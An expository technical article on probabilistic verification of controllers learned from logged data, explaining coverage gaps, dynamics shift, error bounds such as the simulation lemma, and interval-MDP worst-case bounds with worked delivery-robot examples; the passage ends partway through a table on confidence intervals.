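# Data Coverage and Dynamics Shift in Controllers Verified from Logged Data

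## What does a guarantee computed from logged data promise?

A controller is a rule that decides what a machine does next, such as which way a warehouse robot turns, when a car brakes, or how much of a drug a pump delivers. Engineers can use a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings to calculate how often a controller will lead to an accident, a practice known as probabilistic verification. The calculation needs the probability of every step in the model. These probabilities are unknown for most real systems, so engineers usually estimate them from recordings of an earlier controller at work. But the guarantee concerns a new controller, which may encounter situations that the recordings don't cover, and the world may have changed since the recordings were made.

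Researchers in formal verification and machine learning have both worked on this problem, mostly using different terms. In machine learning it falls under offline reinforcement learning, which means learning how to act from a fixed set of past data, without being able to test new actions.

### Models, policies and where they lead

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which represents the controller, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) also allows policies that depend on the whole history,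 but a policy that depends only on the current state keeps the model finite.

Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

To verify a controller is to compute some property of this chain. For safety the usual property is a reachability probability: the chance $x_\pi(s)$ that a run from state $s$ ever enters a set $T$ of bad states, such as crashes. It equals 1 inside $T$ and 0 in states from which the chain cannot get to $T$. Everywhere else it satisfies

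$$x_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, x_\pi(s').$$

For a limit of $k$ steps, one assigns 1 to states in $T$ and 0 to all others, then applies the right-hand side $k$ times. Probabilistic model checkers, of which PRISM and Storm are the best known, do this automatically.

It also matters where a policy spends its time, because that is where the model has to be right. The occupancy of a policy measures this. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

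$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight and the factor in front makes the whole sum to one. In verification it is more natural to count visits outright. Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, compute the expected number of visits to each state, and their implementation in Storm copes with millions of states.

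All of this assumes that $P$ is known. When $P$ comes from data, the strongest guarantee normally available is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the computed value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses. Its true chance of heads very likely lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but the tosses may have been a fluke, and no finite number of them rules that out.

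### From the log to a verified controller

The workflow begins with a logging policy, the one in charge while the data accumulate. It might be a human driver, an older program or a cautious hand-written rule. Each run leaves a trace of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the analyst cuts the traces into single transitions. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give the justification: because the next state depends only on the current state and action, every visit to a pair $(s,a)$ counts as a separate, independent experiment. The analyst then counts how often each pair occurs, $N(s,a)$, and how often each successor follows it, $N(s,a,s')$. The simplest learned model uses the raw frequencies:

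$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

A synthesis algorithm searches this model for a good policy, and a model checker computes the policy's probability of reaching $T$. If that probability is low enough, the new controller goes into service.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) take much the same approach in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using four simulated benchmarks and extra safeguards against estimation error. They generate a dataset with a baseline policy, compute a new policy from it, and score the new policy in the true MDP, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the methods without the safeguards produced policies that missed the goal and contained unsafe actions when the datasets were small. They could score the policies this way because they built the environments, but an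 operator in the field has no true MDP to score against and must rely on the statistical guarantee instead.

A fixed log is also the most limited form of access to a system. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, rank three forms from most to least powerful: trying any action in any state, running simulations from the initial state, and receiving a finished batch of data, such as a log, with no control over what it contains.

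### The claim, with its conditions

Suppose the workflow has been done properly, with an allowance for estimation error. The claim that comes out reads as follows. *With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the making of the log, a run of controller $\pi$ from the initial state $s_0$ enters the bad states $T$ with probability at most $p$.* In symbols, with $D$ for the log and $M^*$ for the true MDP,

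$$\Pr_D\big( x_\pi^{M^*}(s_0) \le p \big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

It depends on a number of conditions, some of which are easy to overlook:

- The recorded state contains everything that influences the next state. If crashes depend on whether the floor is wet and the log omits the floor, the MDP is the wrong model.
- The transitions recorded for each state and action are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
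- The labels are right: every state that ought to count as a crash is in $T$.
- The analyst knows which transitions are possible (the "grey-box" case) or, failing that, knows a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition (the usual assumption in the "black-box" case).
- The margin for estimation error, usually a confidence interval around each probability, covers all the estimates jointly and not merely one at a time.
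- The analyst fixed the amount of data in advance, or used a method that permits repeated looks.
- The controller in service is the one that passed verification, it starts where the calculation assumed, and it meets the same transition probabilities as the log.

Without the condition on possible transitions, the claim can fail completely. Kueffner and colleagues consider the chance that a coin tossed forever will eventually land heads. This chance is 1 if heads has any probability above 0, and 0 otherwise. No finite run of tails can show which case holds. The same is true of a robot that might, once in a million steps, slip into a state nobody has recorded.

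Published work has often broken the condition on repeated looks. A team that adds data, recomputes and stops as soon as the result looks good enough has many opportunities to get a good result by chance. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier procedures of this kind used their full confidence allowance in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

The claim contains two probabilities, and readers of safety cases easily confuse them. The number $p$ describes the runs, a fraction of which will end badly even with perfect knowledge of the environment. The number $\delta$ describes the chance that the log was so unrepresentative that the computed bound is false. Statisticians call the randomness of the runs aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance about the probabilities epistemic uncertainty. The position paper *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, 2023) argues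 that ordinary MDPs capture aleatoric uncertainty well but do not deal robustly with epistemic uncertainty.

The two can differ widely in size. Galesloot and colleagues accept a 10% chance of faulty intervals in all four benchmarks, while the risk they tolerate from a permitted action is 20% in three of them and 1% in the fourth, a Pacman maze. (Their limit applies to each action separately, on the assumption that the safest available actions follow, and leaves out risk already run. It is therefore weaker than a bound on the whole run.)

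If $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$ in the claim above, then before the log is collected, the chance that the eventual controller crashes on its first trip could be as high as 11%. Up to 10% comes from the chance that the log is misleading, in which case the guarantee doesn't limit the probability of a crash, and up to 1% comes from bad luck on the trip. Bad luck averages out over a large fleet, but the error from a misleading log doesn't, because every vehicle shares it.

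### A robot with two routes

A small example shows how the workflow can go wrong. A delivery robot can take a wide route or a narrow one, and each trip ends in arrival or a crash. The MDP has three states (start, arrived, crashed) and two actions at the start. The log holds 10,000 trips.

| Route | Trips in the log | Crashes in the log | Estimated crash rate | True crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
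| Wide | 9,900 | 99 | 1% | 1% |
| Narrow | 100 | 0 | 0% | 2% |

A model built from raw frequencies gives the narrow route a crash probability of zero. The synthesis algorithm selects the safest policy under that model, so it returns the controller that always takes the narrow route. The model checker then computes a risk of 0%, which is correct for the learned model. In service, the controller crashes in 2% of its trips, about twice as often as the policy it replaced.

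If the narrow route has a 2% crash rate, a log of 100 trips on it will show no crashes with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, and exactly one crash with probability of about 27%. One crash would give it an estimated crash rate of 1%, the same as the wide route's. So in about 40% of such logs, the more dangerous route looks at least as safe as the other. The problem grows with more options. If the robot had ten narrow routes like this one, each with 100 recorded trips, the chance that at least one had no recorded crashes would be 76%, and a synthesis algorithm that looks for the lowest estimate would find it. Optimizing over a learned model tends to steer the new controller towards options that look safer in the log than they are, and this error happens most easily with rarely tried options.

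If the robot had never taken the narrow route, the verified figure would depend on the model's convention for unrecorded actions. In the plain frequency model of Galesloot and colleagues, an unrecorded action has zero probability of leading to any successor state, so the narrow route could never lead to a crash. Chen and colleagues spread the probability evenly over all states, only to keep the model well formed. Here that gives crashing, arriving and returning to the start a probability of one third each, so the probability of eventually crashing is one half. Both groups add safeguards so that their results don't depend on these placeholders, but the results of a frequency model without safeguards would.

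### Coverage gaps and dynamics shifts

The robot's trouble on the narrow route comes from a coverage gap. The environment hasn't changed, but the log has little data from where the new controller goes. The logging policy chose the narrow route in 1% of trips and the new controller chooses it in all of them, so its occupancy of that route is 100 times higher. The largest such ratio is called the concentrability coefficient.

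A different failure could occur on the wide route. Suppose somebody puts up a shelf there after the recording ends, and the crash rate rises from 1% to 5%. The log covers this route thoroughly and its estimate was accurate, but a controller verified on it at 1% will crash five times as often. This is a dynamics shift, a change in the transition probabilities. The cause may be unrelated to the robot, or the new controller may cause the change, in which case the environment is "performative".

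Write $\hat x$ for the computed crash probability, $x_{\text{log}}$ for the true one while the log was being made, and $x_{\text{dep}}$ for the true one in service. Then

$$x_{\text{dep}} - \hat x = (x_{\text{log}} - \hat x) + (x_{\text{dep}} - x_{\text{log}}).$$

A coverage gap makes the first bracket large. On the narrow route, the first bracket is two percentage points and the second is zero. On the wide route, which has a new shelf, the first is zero and the second is four percentage points.

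Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between incomplete coverage and an environment that changes after data collection. They add that errors from coverage gaps compound in longer tasks, because a small error can carry the machine into states that are rare in the data, where further errors are more likely. The terminology in other papers can be misleading. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use "distribution shift" to mean that the target policy visits different states and actions from the logging policy. This is a matter of coverage, and it arises even if the environment never changes.

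More data from the logging policy can close a coverage gap only in situations that policy reaches. If the robot keeps choosing the narrow route in 1% of trips, another 10,000 trips add about 100 on that route, and the chance that all 200 narrow-route trips are free of crashes falls below 2%. If the operator closed the narrow route after the first 100 trips on it, the chance of a crash-free record there would stay at 13% however long the log became. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a choice between two options with noisy rewards, one averaging 1 and the other 0. The log contains a single trial of the worse option and any number of trials of the better. Choosing the option with the higher recorded average gives an expected reward at least 0.075 below that of the better option, no matter how large the log is.

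After a dynamics shift, more of the old data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the outdated probability more precise. New data may not help much either if the analyst pools them with the old. A hundred new trips past the shelf, with five crashes, would move the estimate for the wide route from 1% to 1.04%. Standard PAC intervals don't solve this problem, because the inequality behind them assumes samples from a fixed distribution, as Suilen and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Including old data can even make results worse. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) analyses how shift and coverage jointly determine whether past data are informative. It describes an earlier algorithm that combines old and new data and can do worse under a large shift than a method that uses only new data.

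## How do errors in transition probabilities change a reachability probability?

A learned model's transition probabilities are never exactly right, even where the log has plenty of data. These errors hardly matter in some states, but in others an error of one part in five thousand can change a crash probability by 14 percentage points. For a fixed controller, an exact formula gives the resulting change in the reachability probability and also explains the looser error bounds in the literature.

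### An exact formula

For a fixed controller, let $P(s' \mid s)$ and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ be the transition probabilities of the true and the learned Markov chain. Let $x(s)$ and $\hat x(s)$ be the corresponding probabilities of ever reaching the set of bad states $T$ from $s$. A run ends when it enters an absorbing state, which is either a state in $T$, where both probabilities are 1, or a safe final state such as "arrived", where both are 0. At all other states, $x$ and $\hat x$ satisfy the reachability equation from the previous section, each with its own chain's transition probabilities.

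Subtract the learned chain's equation from the true chain's, then add and subtract $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\hat x(s')$:

$$x(s) - \hat x(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\big[x(s') - \hat x(s')\big] + e(s), \qquad e(s) = \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big]\, \hat x(s').$$

The term $e(s)$ is the one-step error. It is the mistake that comes from using the wrong probabilities for a single step out of $s$, with the learned model supplying the value of wherever that step leads. The rest of the right-hand side is the original difference, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again therefore picks up one more $e(s)$ for each step the true chain takes before it ends. The result is

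$$x(s_0) - \hat x(s_0) = \sum_{s \text{ not absorbing}} v(s)\, e(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ in the true chain. If $Q$ is the matrix of true transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states, the visits are the entries of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ in the row for $s_0$. Textbooks call this the fundamental matrix. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses bounds on its entries to show that small perturbations change a value only slightly.

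The identity holds only if the expected visits are finite, so the true chain must end with probability 1. Suppose a parked robot stays parked forever, but the learned model gives it a 0.001 chance per step of rolling into a wall. The true crash probability is 0 and the learned one is 1. Every successor has the value 1 in the learned model, so the one-step error is zero, but the number of visits is infinite, so the formula gives infinity times zero, which is undefined.

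Swapping the roles of the two chains gives a mirrored version:

$$x(s_0) - \hat x(s_0) = \sum_{s \text{ not absorbing}} \hat v(s) \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big]\, x(s').$$

This version uses visit counts from the learned chain and values from the true chain. For the parked robot, it gives the correct result of $-1$, which is 1,000 visits times an error of $-0.001$. Jamieson states the discounted version in this form in *lecture 2b* of a university reinforcement learning course.

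Neither version is fully computable, because the analyst doesn't know $v$ in the first or $x$ in the second. But $x$ always lies between 0 and 1, so the mirrored version gives a usable bound:

$$|x(s_0) - \hat x(s_0)| \le \sum_{s \text{ not absorbing}} \hat v(s)\, \mathrm{TV}(s), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(s) = \tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big|.$$

$\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. A model checker can compute $\hat v$, and statistical methods can bound $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ using the counts in the log.

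The identity counts the new controller's visits, so an error in a state which that controller visits often can do harm even if the logging policy rarely went there. An error matters only when it moves probability between successors with different values. For example, a model that confuses two equally safe corridors still gives the right crash probability, even though its transition probabilities are wrong.

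### A small error, 769 times over

On the delivery robot's narrow route, each trip involved one uncertain step, so an error of two percentage points in the transition probability caused an error of two points in the result. In long-running tasks, the two errors can differ in size. Suppose a patrol robot reaches its goal with probability 0.001 in each step, fails with probability 0.0003, and otherwise stays in the same state. The log contains 10,000 steps, with ten arrivals and one failure, so the learned model has the right arrival probability but underestimates the failure probability as 0.0001. Such a log is not unusual, since 10,000 steps contain three failures on average and about 15% of logs of this length contain exactly one.

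The true probability of eventual failure is $0.0003/0.0013$, or 23.1%. In the learned model it is $0.0001/0.0011$, or 9.1%. To recover the gap from the identity, start with the one-step error. The learned model has 0.0002 too little probability on "fail", which has value 1, and 0.0002 too much on "carry on", which has value 0.0909:

$$e = 0.0002 \times 1 - 0.0002 \times 0.0909 \approx 0.000182.$$

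The true chain leaves the patrolling state with probability 0.0013 per step, so it visits that state $1/0.0013 \approx 769$ times on average. Multiplying this by 0.000182 gives about 0.14, the gap of 14 points. The computable bound from the mirrored version is a little larger, at $909 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.18$, or 18 points.

Dividing the arrival and failure probabilities by ten in both models makes the estimation error ten times smaller, but the robot then patrols for ten times as long, and the two failure probabilities remain 23.1% and 9.1%. So no fixed accuracy in the transition probabilities is enough for every system. The error has to be small compared with the probability of leaving the state.

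### With a time limit

A limit of $k$ steps caps the number of times an error can act. Let $x_k$ and $\hat x_k$ be the probabilities of reaching $T$ within $k$ steps. The same subtraction, done one step at a time, gives

$$x_k(s_0) - \hat x_k(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s_t) - \hat P(s' \mid s_t)\big)\, \hat x_{k-1-t}(s')\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the true chain after $t$ steps. The values $\hat x_{k-1-t}$ lie between 0 and 1, so each term is at most the total variation error in the current state, and

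$$|x_k(s_0) - \hat x_k(s_0)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(s_t)\big].$$

This bound holds whether or not the chain ends. If the error is at most $\eta$ in every state, the right-hand side is at most $k\eta$. The figures for the patrol robot, where $\eta = 0.0002$, are as follows.

| Time limit | True failure probability | Learned | Gap (points) | Bound from expected errors (points) | $k\eta$ (points) |
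|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1,000 steps | 16.8% | 6.1% | 10.7 | 11.2 | 20 |
| None | 23.1% | 9.1% | 14.0 | 15.4 | No limit |

The bound from expected errors stays close to the real gap because it includes only errors from before the run ends. The cruder bound, $k\eta$, keeps growing and exceeds 100 percentage points after 5,000 steps.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves on the crude bound $k\eta$, where $\eta$ is the error per step and $k$ is the number of steps. It tracks the overlap between the two chains' state distributions, which is the probability on which the chains still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of this overlap, so after $k$ steps the distributions differ by at most $1-(1-\eta)^k$, which can't exceed 1. With an error of 1% per step and a limit of 100 steps,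 the crude bound is 100% and the improved bound is 63%.

### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, a result of this kind is called a simulation lemma. The lemma goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh were designing algorithms to explore an unknown MDP and needed a criterion for when the data on a state are good enough. Their lemma applies to a model with $N$ states, runs of $T$ steps and a maximum return of $G$. (Here $T$ is a number of steps, not a set of bad states.) If every transition probability and expected reward is within $\alpha$ of the truth, with $\alpha$ of the order of $(\varepsilon/NTG)^2$, a policy's returns in the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The lemma covers all policies for discounted returns, but for average returns it covers only those whose average settles within about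 $T$ steps.

The proof splits the runs into two groups. The first group contains runs that use a transition whose probability is below a small threshold $\beta$, and such runs occur with probability at most $\beta NT$. On the other runs, an absolute error of $\alpha$ is a relative error of at most $\alpha/\beta$ per step, which compounds over $T$ steps to a factor of at most $(1+\alpha/\beta)^T$. Kearns and Singh set $\beta = \sqrt\alpha$ to control both groups at once, and this choice produces the square.

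The argument is enough to show that a polynomial amount of data suffices, but it is far too conservative for verification. With three states, 1,000 steps, a maximum return of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the constants in the proof require each transition probability to be accurate to about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. For a reachability probability with the same time limit, the bound $k\eta$ requires a total variation error of at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

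The modern version is linear in the error. For rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and that the analyst knows exactly, Lobel and Parr give it as

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the expected total of discounted rewards. The identity explains the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$. One is the total number of discounted visits and the other is the largest value that a state can have. A reachability probability is never more than 1, so it would need only the first.

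Even this bound can be useless. At $\gamma = 0.99$ no value exceeds 100, but an error of $\eta = 0.02$ gives a bound of 198. The usual proof adds a new error at every step as if the two chains still agreed completely, so it counts the same lost probability more than once. The overlap argument gives a bound of $\gamma\eta/\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\eta)\big]$, which is 66 here. Lobel and Parr also construct two models whose values differ by exactly this amount, so nobody can improve on the bound without knowing more than the size of the largest error.

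Choosing the controller that performs best in the learned model gives a true performance within twice the bound of the true optimum, because the model can overestimate the chosen controller's performance and underestimate that of the truly best one.

Discounting makes a value robust by treating the run as if it could stop at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. If the patrol robot's designers discounted failures at 0.99 per step, the true value would be 2.6% and the learned value 0.9%, a gap of less than two percentage points. But the estimate improves because the calculation leaves out most of the risk. A failure at step 500, for example, would carry less than 1% of its full weight.

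### Why unbounded properties are fragile

Without a time limit or a discount, long stays in a state can multiply a small error by an arbitrarily large factor. The extreme case is a transition missing from the model. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step and otherwise stays in its current state, a log of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no crash. A model built from the raw frequencies then predicts that the robot will stay there forever, so it gives a crash probability of 0 when the true probability is 1. The identity still holds, because an expected one million visits times a one-step error of one in a million equals the total error of 1.

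The computable bound exposes the problem here, because the learned chain never leaves the state and $\hat v$ is therefore infinite. But an analyst can easily hide the problem again. Model checkers assign the value 0 to any state with no path to $T$, and if the analyst then treats this state as a safe ending, the sum no longer includes it. The error is then in the boundary conditions, where the formula assumes that the two models agree.

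In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) consider a choice between two actions, one of which leaves a safe state with an unknown probability $p$. Observing such an exit takes about $1/p$ attempts, so they conclude that no sample size that depends only on the number of states and actions, the accuracy and the confidence is enough for every $p$. Such sample sizes do exist for properties with a time limit or a discount.

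Their remedy is to assume one more number, the recurrence time $T$. Call a group of connected states that a run can't leave a closed set. Then $T$ is the smallest number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, visited every state of some closed set twice. If the analyst learns every transition probability to within $\varepsilon/(|S|\,T)$, the best policy in the learned model is within $6\varepsilon$ of the true optimum. The patrol robot has a recurrence time of about 2,300 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so this guarantee would require an accuracy of about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. The error in its log is 0.0002, almost 30 times too large.

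The recurrence time is unknown, however. Perez and colleagues bound it using the smallest positive transition probability, but for the patrol robot their formula gives about $8 \times 10^{11}$ steps instead of 2,300. Kearns and Singh rely on the related mixing time, but Meggendorfer and colleagues say that a mixing time is as hard to compute as the value it is meant to help estimate.

The same fragility affects merging states that behave alike, which engineers often do to simplify a model before running a model checker. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and move to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A distance between 0 and 1 measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two states are at distance 0.05, so every property in a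 broad logic has nearly the same value in both, but an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities makes the distance jump to 1. Merging two states that are nearly identical in the learned model could therefore give badly wrong results for the true one.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter notion of equivalence that rules out such jumps. Roughly, it requires that the two states can be run side by side, each with its own correct probabilities, so that the runs meet in the same state with probability 1. The 2026 paper proves that for bisimilar states this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and gives a polynomial-time test for all pairs. The test takes little computation beyond that needed for the distance, so it is worth running before merging states in a model built from data.

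### Condition numbers

A condition number measures how much a small change in an input affects a result. Mathematicians have studied condition numbers for Markov chains since the 1960s, at first for the long-run share of time a chain spends in each state. Su and Rosenblum (2013) introduced them to verification in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*. They treat the distribution over next states as uncertain in one or more states. If the absolute errors in one such distribution add up to $\Delta$, the reachability probability changes by at most about $\kappa\Delta$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number for that state.

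For one uncertain state $s$, the identity shows what $\kappa$ consists of:

$$\kappa = \tfrac12\, v(s)\, \Big(\max_{s'} x(s') - \min_{s'} x(s')\Big),$$

with the maximum and minimum taken over the possible successors of $s$. It is the number of visits times half the difference between the best and the worst outcome of a step. One of Su and Rosenblum's examples is a frog that hops between four rocks, starting on any of them with equal probability. The question is how likely it is to reach the fourth rock without landing on the third, and only the hops from the first rock are uncertain. Before the matter is settled, the frog visits the first rock 0.625 times on average. Its successors include the third rock, with value 0, and the fourth, with value 1. So $\kappa$ should be 0.3125, and this is the number that Su and Rosenblum report. When they moved 0.002 of probability from the third rock to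 the fourth, a total change of 0.004, the result rose from 0.5 by 0.00125, exactly as predicted.

But the prediction is only a linear approximation. In a second example, a protocol by which devices choose their own network addresses, a total change of 0.006 moved the result slightly beyond the predicted range. The excess was tiny there, but it can be large when the error affects how long a run lasts. Suppose the patrol robot's estimated failure probability of 0.0001 is correct, but its true chance of arriving is also 0.0001 instead of 0.001. The linear estimate, which uses the learned model's 909 visits, predicts that the failure probability will rise by 7 points. It actually rises by 41 points, from 9.1% to 50%, because the real robot patrols for 5,000 steps on average. A condition number is therefore useful for finding the transitions that need more data, but it doesn't guarantee a limit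 on how far the result can move.

Another approach builds a margin for error into the verification. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017) does this for systems with continuous states. The method calculates with a simplified model and allows for deviations in its outputs and transition probabilities. If the simplified model satisfies a property with this allowance, the original system also satisfies it under a suitably adapted controller.

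### One chain for every property

Engineers may want to learn a chain once and check many properties later, including some they haven't thought of yet. A temporal logic precisely defines the set of properties they could check. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, as in "every request eventually gets a response". Computation tree logic (CTL) describes what can happen from each state, as in "a safe stop always remains possible".

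In general, no finite amount of data is enough for LTL. Suppose a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.501 in the learned model. The probability that more than 50.05% of the first ten million tosses are heads is below 0.1% for the real coin and above 99.9% in the model. LTL can express this event as a formula, and for any smaller error in the coin's probability, a similar formula with more tosses gives a similar gap.

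For CTL, a single bound can cover all properties, because each one reduces to reaching some set of states, possibly while avoiding others. For a given target, consider the states from which the chain can still reach it but hasn't yet. Let $c$ be the smallest probability, over these states, of leaving this undecided region within $\ell$ steps. If the total variation error is at most $\eta$ everywhere, the error in the reachability probability is at most

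$$\frac{2\,\ell\,\eta}{c}.$$

The ratio $\ell/c$ is an upper limit on the expected time in the undecided region, so the bound again reflects how repeated visits amplify the error. An analyst can calculate the ratio from the learned chain alone. For the patrol robot, $\ell = 1$ and $c = 0.0011$, and the bound is 36 points, while the true gap is 14.

To use this bound, the analyst must know which transitions are possible (the grey-box case) and add a small amount to the count of each, so that the model includes them all. Every state with more than one possible successor needs its own samples, even if runs rarely enter it. The number of samples per state also grows with the square of the largest $\ell/c$. For a chain like the patrol robot's, each such state needs about a million times as many samples as it takes to estimate one transition probability to the same accuracy. The bound doesn't extend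 to formulas with probability thresholds inside them, such as "the robot reaches a state from which the risk is below 1%", because a tiny error can put a state on the wrong side of the threshold. The analyst also needs to choose the statistical inequality carefully, since Meggendorfer and colleagues found it unclear how one formula in the verification literature, the "Chen bound", was derived and whether it is correct.

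Estimating a single property can require much less data if the log comes from the controller being verified. If the log consists of complete runs, each from the initial state to an absorbing state, the failure probability in the raw-frequency model exactly equals the fraction of recorded runs that failed. This is because every recorded arrival in a non-absorbing state has a matching departure, so the average recorded visits solve the equations for the expected visits in the learned chain. The errors in separate transitions cancel out, and the accuracy depends on the number of runs, regardless of their length. The patrol robot's 10,000 steps make up only eleven runs, one of which failed, so the model's failure probability is 1/11, or 9.1%. A new controller chooses the recorded actions in different proportions, so arrivals and departures no longer match and the errors no longer cancel out.

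## How can a new controller be verified from a fixed log?

An analyst can use statistical methods to derive limits on each unknown transition probability from the log, then compute the new controller's highest crash probability consistent with all of them. This figure is an upper bound on the controller's risk at a stated confidence level, even if the logging policy behaved quite differently. If the log has little data on the states the controller reaches, the bound will be high, perhaps 100%.

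### From counts to a worst case

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard construction for a fixed set of recorded transitions:

1. Count the transitions in the log, as for a raw-frequency model.
2. Choose a total error budget $\delta$ and divide it by the number $m$ of unknown transition probabilities.
3. For each unknown probability, compute an interval that contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta/m$.
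4. Build an interval MDP, which has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP but an interval in place of each transition probability.
5. Compute the controller's highest crash probability over all the ordinary MDPs that fit inside the intervals.

The division in step 2 relies on the union bound: the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $\delta$. This holds even if the errors depend on each other. The intervals widen slowly as the number of unknown probabilities grows. With a total budget of 5% and the simplest type of interval, a model with a million unknown probabilities needs intervals twice as wide as a model with two, for the same number of samples per pair.

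Step 5 uses robust value iteration. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of distributions over next states that respect the intervals for $(s,a)$ and sum to one. Starting from 1 in the bad states $T$ and 0 elsewhere, the algorithm repeats

$$\bar x_{k+1}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \bar x_k(s')$$

for every state outside $T$. After $k$ rounds, $\bar x_k(s_0)$ is an upper bound on the probability of a crash within $k$ steps. To find the controller with the lowest worst-case risk, the algorithm takes the minimum over actions instead of the average. For a property without a time limit, the values rise towards the bound from below, so a tool that stops too early will understate the risk unless it also computes a limit from above.

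Suilen and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding the maximum inside the formula. It assigns each successor its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability, filling the worst successors up to their upper limits first. Suppose an action leads to a crash (value 1), a wet patch (crash probability 0.3 from there) or clear floor (0.05). The log's frequencies are 2%, 17% and 81%, each with a margin of eight points. The lower limits are 0%, 9% and 73%, which leaves 18% to distribute. The crash gets 10%, which brings it to its upper limit, and the wet patch gets the other 8%. The worst distribution is 10%, 17% and 73%, with a crash probability of 18.8%, compared with 11.2% for the raw frequencies.

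This procedure picks the worst distribution separately for each state and action, an independence assumption called rectangularity. Rectangularity keeps the calculation fast, whereas Suilen and colleagues report that the general problem with dependencies is NP-hard. But it can make the result too cautious. If one leaking roof determines how wet every corridor is, the calculation may still combine a wet floor in one corridor with a dry floor in the next, because that combination is the worst.

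### Which interval?

Verification tools have mostly used Hoeffding's inequality. For $k$ crashes in $n$ trials and an error probability of $\alpha$, it gives

$$\frac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is the same whether the observed frequency is 0% or 50%, although the frequency of a rare event varies much less from sample to sample. The Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the crash rate at which $k$ or fewer crashes in $n$ trials would have probability $\alpha/2$, and its lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more crashes would have that probability. If only the upper limit matters, $\alpha$ can replace $\alpha/2$. With no crashes, the upper limit $u$ then solves $(1-u)^n = \alpha$, so $u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$.

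Each of the delivery robot's trips ends in arrival or a crash, so one number, the crash probability, is enough to describe each route. Splitting a 5% total chance of error evenly between the two routes allows 2.5% for each upper limit on that probability.

| Route | Crashes / trips | Raw estimate | Hoeffding upper limit | Clopper-Pearson upper limit | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 / 100 | 0% | 13.6% | 3.6% | 2% |
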